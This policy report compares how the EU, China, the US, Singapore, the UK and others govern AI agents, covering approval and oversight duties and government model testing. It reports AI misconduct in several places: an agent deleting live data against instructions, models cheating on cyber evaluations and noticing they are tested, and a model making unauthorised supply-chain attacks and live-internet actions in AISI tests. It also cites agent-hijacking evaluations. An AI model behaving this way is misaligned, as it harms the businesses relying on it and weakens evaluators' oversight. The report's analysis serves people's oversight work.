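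The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a ready-made way to comply. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before its release. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused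 to sign.

High-risk systems have much longer lists of duties. The provider has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life,
- use training and test data of suitable quality,
- keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically,
- give deployers clear instructions,
- design the system so that people can oversee it,
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security,
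- assess whether the system conforms to the Act before selling it, and register it in an EU database if it is for one of the listed uses.

For most listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Deployers must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers before using such a system on them.

The general office agent that ranked job applicants would have to meet all of these requirements, but the purchasing agent would not, because buying parts isn't a listed use. Under the Act, the main duty of the purchasing agent's provider is to design the agent so that people dealing with it directly know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty applies if the agent negotiates by email with the supplier's sales staff, but it doesn't limit the size of an order.

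The duties start at different times, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, has moved the most demanding ones:

- August 1, 2024: the Act entered into force.
- February 2, 2025: bans on practices such as harmful manipulation began to apply.
- August 2, 2025: the duties for general-purpose models began.
- August 2, 2026: most of the remaining rules began, including the duty to disclose that a system is an AI. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
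- August 2, 2027: general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- December 2, 2027: the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, will begin. The original date was August 2, 2026.
- August 2, 2028: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will begin. The original date was August 2, 2027.

The delay came mainly because the harmonised standards were late. Without them, companies would have had to meet broad requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy with no agreed way to show they had done so. The Commission first proposed linking the start date to the standards being ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty but will apply even if the standards are late again.

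### China's tiers

Article 11 of China's Implementation Opinions, which sets out the tiers described earlier, is closer to a set of duties specifically for AI agents than any American or European rule. It calls for filing (registration with the authorities), testing and recall in sensitive sectors, while the provider's own assessment is mostly enough elsewhere.

A company can usually correct faulty software by sending out an update, but an update won't reverse orders an agent may already have placed or records it may have changed. A recall duty at least makes someone responsible for getting the faulty version out of use. The purchasing agent, as office software, would most likely fall in the lighter tier, much as it does in the EU.

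The Opinions are government policy that sets goals for Chinese officials, so a company cannot breach them as it could a statute. The claim that they became "enforceable" on July 15, 2026 appears to be wrong. That date seems to belong to the interim rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, which are binding and took effect that day.

China has other binding rules that can apply to AI agents. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, make companies that offer it to the public responsible for the content their systems generate. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The measures don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't cover a purchasing agent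 used only by a manufacturer's own staff. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is technical guidance and creates no legal duties. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024. That version paired each type of risk, in the technology or in its uses, with technical and organisational countermeasures. Version 2.0, a year later, gave more attention to loss of control and proposed grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Article 11 takes a similar approach. Chinese regulators often try out ideas in guidance and standards before making them binding, so a company that sells agents in China has good reason to treat both documents as a preview of later rules.

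### Singapore, the UK, Japan and South Korea

In its framework for agents, Singapore asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before using an agent, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. There is no penalty for ignoring the framework. Unlike SB 53 and the EU's rules for models, it is addressed mainly to the companies that build and use agents, so it offers companies in Dublin and Munich more practical advice than most of the statutes do.

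The UK has no general AI statute, and its regulators apply existing consumer, data protection and other law to agents. This means companies don't have to deal with a new set of definitions. But no law requires anyone to assess the dangers of a frontier model before releasing it, because the existing laws were not written with such models in mind.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 1, 2025, places very light duties on companies. They must make an effort to use AI responsibly and to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the act has no penalties. It is stronger in legal form than the White House accord, though the accord's terms are more specific.

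South Korea's AI Basic Act, which resembles the EU's AI Act, took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring and loan decisions. Providers of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks over the model's life, though the detailed rules limit this duty to the most advanced models. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

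| Instrument | Main duty | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, internal checks, external audit, board oversight | Promise by six companies | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Statute | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a statement filed with the state | Statute | January 1, 2027 |
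| EU: general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Statute | August 2, 2025 |
| EU: models with systemic risk | Also evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Statute, with an optional code | August 2, 2025 |
| EU: high-risk systems | Risk management, logs, human oversight, conformity assessment | Statute | December 2, 2027 (listed uses); August 2, 2028 (products) |
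| China's Implementation Opinions | Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors; self-assessment elsewhere | Government policy | Issued May 8, 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Limit risks, assign responsibility, apply controls, inform users | Voluntary guidance | Version 1.5 issued May 20, 2026 |
| UK | Obey existing consumer, data and sector laws | Statutes not specific to AI | Already in force |
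| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government policy | Statute without penalties | September 1, 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notify users; manage risks of high-impact AI and the largest models | Statute | January 22, 2026 |

### Flexible promises or binding duties

The main argument for promises is that agents change faster than legislatures can act. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the signing of the accord, the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The best evidence for this view comes from the EU, where legislators settled the high-risk duties in 2024 and then had to postpone them because the standards weren't ready. The six American companies went from a signed accord to a list of deadlines in only about two months.

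Those deadlines, however, are mostly for hiring people and writing plans, so it is too early to know what the accord will achieve. Earlier promises have a mixed record. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them, and the average was a little over half of the possible points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on the promise to protect models from theft. The method probably makes companies look worse than they are, since a company can have good security without disclosing it. But this is a weakness of the promises as much as of the study, because outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping them without that disclosure.

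In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public several weeks before publishing a safety report. British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google disagreed, and there was no procedure for resolving the dispute.

Companies sometimes volunteer awkward facts. Before signing the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and Mascellino connects the accord's wording on hacking with those disclosures. So companies can adapt their promises to events quickly, but this depends on their continuing to believe that disclosure is in their interest.

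Binding duties have a shorter record, and compliance with them has also been disputed. Once SB 53 took effect, large developers had to publish frameworks and could no longer drop parts of them without saying so. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute resembles the one over Gemini, except that California's attorney general can take such a case to court. But making companies liable for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

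A statute also binds companies that don't want to take part. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but must still meet the legal duties behind it. The accord, by contrast, places no obligations on Microsoft or Amazon.

Secrecy is another problem with the voluntary approach. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models, set up under the June 2026 executive order, is confidential. That September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that a private rulebook may give some companies a head start, and quotes Trahan's view that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

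On this evidence, California's approach, which New York has copied, looks better than either a promise alone or a detailed code. Each company chooses its own safety methods, so the law doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, but the company must publish those methods, follow them and tell the truth about them. The accord's signatories could accept these requirements with little extra work, since they have already promised to meet most of them.

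It would still leave a large gap for agents. SB 53 deals with catastrophes and model developers, while a purchasing agent is more likely to lose a few hundred thousand euros because the company that built or installed it chose its permissions badly. There is hardly any record to assess for those companies, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun and won't cover purchasing when they do, China's tiers are a few months old and not yet law, and Singapore's advice is optional. The Dublin company could sell its agent today, with no limit on order size, without breaking any of the AI-specific duties in the table.

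## Human control over what an agent may do

None of the rules compared here would have legally required a person in Munich to approve the €400,000 order. Singapore's framework and a guide from five allied governments recommend such a check, but both are voluntary. The EU's binding duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and they mostly require that people be able to monitor and stop a system.

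### Approval, supervision and reversal

Rules and guidance often use "human oversight" or "human in the loop" for several different things:

- **Approval** comes before an action. The agent prepares the order, and nothing reaches the supplier until a person agrees.
- **Supervision** happens while the agent works. A person watches, or receives alerts, and can step in.
- **Stopping and reversing** means that someone can switch the agent off or undo what it has done.

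Approval fails if the person doesn't read the request. Supervision fails if the agent acts faster than the person watching it can respond, and an agent can send an order in a second. Reversal often fails when the action involves somebody else. The manufacturer can restore its own database from a backup, but it may need the supplier's consent to cancel an order. IMDA therefore treats entering into a contract or sale as hard to reverse. The most important checks on a purchasing agent are those made before it places an order.

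The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which is Five Eyes guidance, separates the three kinds of control more clearly than any other official document. It recommends mandatory approval for steps that involve a decision, live monitoring and interruption during the task, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

### Article 6 of China's Implementation Opinions

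Article 6 divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. In Geopolitechs' translation, users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them, and the agent may not exceed the user's authorisation.

The article doesn't assign any decisions to these classes. A manufacturer might sensibly let a purchasing agent compare prices on its own, require authorisation for orders, and keep the choice of a new main supplier for itself. But a company could also let the agent place any order on its own without contradicting the text.

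It is also unclear what final authority means for actions the agent takes alone. It most naturally means that the user can find out what the agent did, stop it and, where possible, undo the action. It can't mean prior approval, because then the agent would never act alone. Other parts of the Opinions fit this reading, since they call for tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and for traceable records in important settings. On that reading, Article 6 gives the user the least control over actions that bind someone else, such as placing an order.

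Article 6 does not bind companies directly, but China's payment industry has started turning similar ideas into working rules. On August 24, 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, whose members include commercial banks and all the major licensed payment companies, issued a convention on payments by agents. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026), members must define the limits of an agent's authority, verify the user's identity and intention, and use measures such as transaction limits. Before launching a service that lets agents start payments themselves, members should notify the association and have human support and fallback procedures ready, Xinhua reported. Users must also be able to switch agent payments off easily.

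The convention is self-regulation, but the central bank supervises the association. A Chinese bank therefore probably has more reason to follow the convention than a software company has to follow Article 6. But the convention covers payments, and a company can owe money before it pays. A transaction limit might keep the €400,000 in the manufacturer's account while the supplier still expects to be paid.

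### The EU's oversight duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all,
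- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

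Article 14 rarely requires a person to approve an AI system's actions in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The office agent that ranks job applicants would need controls that let a recruiter override its ranking, but the recruiter wouldn't have to approve every step.

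The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further by restricting decisions made about a person solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects, so an agent generally can't reject applicants by itself. The restriction protects only individuals, so a company selling parts can't rely on it.

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes the AI Act as already classifying some "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk. But that classification depends on an agent's intended purpose, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to the Munich agent, even if it runs all night unsupervised.

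### Permissions in Singapore's framework and the joint guidance

The advice for companies is much more specific about agents than the EU's statute. IMDA first addresses what an agent can do, then approval. An agent should have only the tools and access its task needs (least privilege). It should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent that answers for it. Its permissions should normally expire and should not pass to other agents. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so an employee who may spend €50,000 could not authorise an agent to spend €400,000.

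IMDA also wants organisations to divide responsibility among specific groups. Senior managers set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security staff protect it, and users follow the rules and report problems. The organisation then defines when the agent must wait for a person. IMDA's examples include payments, actions that could create liability, unusual behaviour, and purchases above an amount the user sets.

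Where possible, IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions written for the model. Instructions can fail, as in Crowell & Moring's account of an agent that deleted a company's live data while trying to fix a problem, despite being explicitly told not to run destructive commands. IMDA's framework describes a firmer limit on a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and protected hardware blocks anything outside the director's authorisation. A similar ceiling would have stopped the Munich order even if nobody had noticed the extra zero.

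The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter about which jobs agents should do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises that agents should never take high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In August 2026, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice, including that a person should review, approve and monitor an agent's actions.

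In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. Requiring approval doesn't help if the agent can give the approval itself. The guidance therefore recommends checking permissions again at each request and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

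In the Shenzhen break-in, a manager who approved every order might never have seen that the agent was entering another company's system. A fixed list of systems the agent could contact would have been more useful.

### What US law requires

No federal statute appears to impose a general duty on private companies to approve, supervise or be able to stop their agents' actions. Two US agencies put their names to the joint guidance, but it is only advice. Crowell & Moring expects it may shape the security terms that the Defense Department and other agencies set for their suppliers, which would make parts of it binding by contract. Senator Kennedy's blocked bill would have required a way to shut models down, but not approval of their actions.

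Some narrower laws do require human control. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever an insurer's software recommends. By January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology in place of people for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, must comply with California privacy regulations that require them to let people opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human reviewer.

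The closest American rule to the Munich problem is the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit limits or outside suitable limits on price and size. It doesn't require a person to approve each trade, which would be unworkable at the speed of modern markets. The rule doesn't apply to a manufacturer buying parts.

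### The €400,000 order under each regime

The table assumes that each regime applies to the manufacturer, which is a separate question.

| Regime | Would a person have had to approve the order? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's Article 6 | Only if the order exceeded what the user had authorised | Government policy |
| China's payment convention | Not the order, though a limit might have stopped the payment | Industry self-regulation |
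| EU AI Act | No, because buying parts is not a high-risk use | Statute |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, on a fair reading | Voluntary guidance |
| Joint guidance | Yes, if the company classed the order as high-impact | Voluntary guidance |
| US federal law | No | No general duty |

Under Article 6, whether the agent exceeded its authority depends on what the user told it to do. If the instruction was to buy €40,000 of parts, the agent clearly exceeded its authority. If it was to keep the warehouse stocked, the manufacturer would find that harder to show. Contract law determines whether the manufacturer must pay for an order it never approved.

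A company that followed the joint guidance closely might not have used the agent for this job, because an order this large is hardly a low-risk task. That advice seems too restrictive for ordinary purchasing if the company can set a firm spending limit.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best field data come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

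The researchers explain this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that a falling approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. However, programmers are unusually well placed to work this way because they can read the agent's code, run tests and return to an earlier version. An office worker who notices a wrong order a minute after the agent sends it has far fewer ways to check or undo what the agent did.

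In the data from other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved was 87% for the simplest goals and 67% for complex ones. These figures are rougher, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see everything that happened in its customers' software.

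Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users were rubber-stamping them, though it is often cited as proof, because most of the requests may well have been harmless. Judging how well users caught harmful requests requires knowing how many of those they refused, which the approval rate doesn't show.

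In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), researchers independent of the agent companies had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent could work well when its plan was good and the user took part where necessary, but people easily put too much trust in plans that merely looked plausible. This gives some reason for concern, because an order for €400,000 of the right parts from a familiar supplier would also look plausible.

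### The objection that approval becomes a formality

Critics of approval rules argue that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, so approval causes delay and creates someone to blame but adds little safety. Anthropic makes part of this argument and opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that position, but a rough calculation supports it. Crowell & Moring cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. If each agent asked for one approval a day and each approval took 30 seconds, the company would need about 156 people working on approvals full time. IMDA also accepts that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale.

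One option is to ask for human approval less often. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

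Companies can also make approval requests easier to judge. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. A manager is more likely to check an order if the prompt reads "This order is ten times larger than your last one" instead of just "Approve order 4471?" Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, according to Inside Privacy, asks users to review approval prompts carefully, but that advice is unlikely to achieve much if the prompts are long or constant.

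IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both measures are ambiguous, since a reviewer of a very good agent should rarely reject anything. Planting a few errors among the requests would be a better test. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into scans.

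Another option is to have software check the agent's actions. Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code that blocks risky actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That may still be better than relying on a tired person to approve each action, but it is a poor safeguard for payments that can't be recovered.

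For purchasing, the most convincing answer is a spending limit that the agent can't change, with a person approving anything above it. Approval requests would then be rare enough for someone to read, and ordinary orders wouldn't have to wait. The limit has to apply to total spending over a period as well as to each order, or the agent could spend €400,000 in ten orders of €40,000. Under the American rule for brokers, checks on price and size can already apply to a series of orders placed within a short time.

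## Safety testing: who tests, what they test and what follows

Governments mostly test AI models, not finished agents, and they usually need the developer's consent. The EU can compel a developer to provide access to a model, and China can keep some public AI services off the market until they pass a security assessment. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on agreements with companies. Singapore leaves testing to the companies themselves, but gives them the most practical advice on testing agents.

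| | Who tests | Can the government compel access? | What they test | Are results public? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intelligence and standards agencies; developers | Not under the June 2026 order | Models, mainly for national security risks | Rarely | Not under the order, but export controls took two models offline |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | No | Models, often working as agents in simulations | Often | No |
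| European Union | Developers, outside evaluators, the AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models | Models now; high-risk systems from December 2027 | Some summaries | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | Providers or assessors they hire, then the authorities | Yes, for services that must file | Mostly the content of answers | Lists of approved services, not scores | Yes, for services that must file |
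| Singapore | Companies and testers they hire | No | Finished applications and agents | If the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |

Under the White House accord, six companies will also hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, as Stan reported.

### Testing a model and testing an agent

A model test measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester chooses. An agent test also has to cover the agent's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. In the purchasing case, the American developer could test whether its model reads price lists correctly or knows how to break into a computer, but not how the Dublin company's agent would behave, because that agent didn't exist yet. The Dublin company could test the agent with sample accounts, but only the Munich manufacturer could test it with the access and spending limits it would have in use.

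Test results for the same model can vary greatly with the attacks used and the number of attempts allowed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), reports how often an outsider could take over an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as email and banking. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts at each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, so these rates don't describe current agents, but they show that limited testing can easily make an agent look safer than it is.

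The UK institute, AISI, has had related problems. Standard evaluations limit the computing power an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes the agent's measured ability. In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model's score may partly reflect shortcuts. In a separate experiment, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running inside a closed test environment, worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. An agent that can tell it is being tested might behave better in the test than in actual use.

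Rare mistakes are hard to catch in testing. Suppose the purchasing agent adds a zero to one order in 1,000, at random. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once in *n* test orders is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 orders and 95% for about 3,000. Software can easily place that many simulated orders, but staff can't check them all by hand, so the company also needs software that compares each order with the correct one.

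### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The main US instrument on testing is an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models.
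2. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
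5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as utilities and banks.

The 30-day period in the fourth step comes before the model goes to trusted partners. News reports often shorten this to 30 days "before release", which suggests release to the public. If a company planned to give hospitals and banks access on October 1, the government could have the model from September 1. The order doesn't set a date for the public release that follows, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

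The review framework is voluntary, though some reports wrongly call it mandatory. The order expressly denies any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the framework "voluntary in form" but notes how much the government is building around it.

The review is also narrow. The benchmarks measure cyber abilities, so a model could be covered because it is good at finding security flaws, but not because it might help someone make a biological weapon or tends to ignore its instructions. The process does not examine the tools and permissions that an agent provider adds later, so the American developer might submit its model for review, while the Dublin company would have nothing to submit.

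### What followed the August deadline

The White House said the framework was complete by the deadline but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then briefed a handful of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, but that the models covered, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret.

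The White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Before the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the deadline may have changed less in practice than the secrecy suggests.

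The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because developers could train models to do well on published questions and attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to justify hiding which kinds of results lead to restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes this distinction and argues that companies can't plan around a standard they can't see.

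### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI was testing models well before the order. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the current administration's policies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

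Under the voluntary agreements, CAISI can examine models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but that total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or how many led a developer to change a model.

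Outsiders have few ways to learn what CAISI's model reviews find. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on these reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The pause evidently wasn't complete, because in July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. That result was probably easier to publish than a worrying one about an American company's unreleased model.

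CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A testing body that answers to the White House may find it harder to report that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's is safe.

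### Whether Washington can stop a release

CAISI has no power to restrict a model, but the Commerce Department has done so through export controls. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security used them against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

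According to the Atlantic Council, the decision followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Fable 5 returned on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

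For its next launch, by contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, before the framework was finished.

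The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and a company whose main product could go offline within hours has a strong reason to accept a government request. But a request backed by the threat of export controls isn't a licence. A licensing law would set out what a company must show, who decides and how the company can appeal. Under the present arrangement, a smaller developer can't know whether the government expects to hear from it.

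A worrying test result does not always delay a release. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections against harmful use. Agent providers therefore got a powerful model with stricter filters, and any later test had to examine those filters too.

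The Atlantic Council proposes letting the Commerce Department restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding, and having emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they share can trigger a ban. Any voluntary scheme with harsh consequences has this weakness. The government could avoid it by basing the decision to review a model on facts it can establish for itself, such as the computing power used in training.

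Stopping one company's release delays the spread of similar capabilities for only a limited time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. That delay may still be long enough to repair important systems, which is the purpose of the order's early access for trusted partners.

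### The UK institute's tests

UK AISI publishes far more than CAISI, and many of its tests have a model act as an agent. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on partnerships with companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

That cooperation has since become less dependable. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. A senior US official defended the request as American policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". The models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, went on sale on September 22, so UK AISI could use them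 like any other customer. However, it would normally need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

UK AISI still published a major result on an OpenAI model that month. It reported on September 28 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had authorised them, so the result concerns what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

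A rate from a simulation depends heavily on how often the scenario gives the agent a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Most purchasing jobs offer little of either, so this result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would often attack someone during ordinary office work. The comparison between the models is more informative than any single rate, and it suggests that an agent provider that replaced an older OpenAI model with GPT-6 Astra should have repeated its safety tests, even if nothing else in the agent had changed.

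UK AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence. Early in 2026, it tested seven models on two of these ranges. In the spring, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Success in a simulation doesn't show that a model would break into a real company's network if an active security team were defending it, but many small companies don't have one.

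Such results go out of date quickly, so a result from the spring is a poor guide to a model released in the autumn. UK AISI also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It describes this set of tasks as narrow, so the trend may not hold for every kind of attack.

Realistic agent tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. A test with no outside connection would have been safer but would have revealed less about how agents behave when they have one. By October 1, AISI had changed the security of its test systems and said more work remained.

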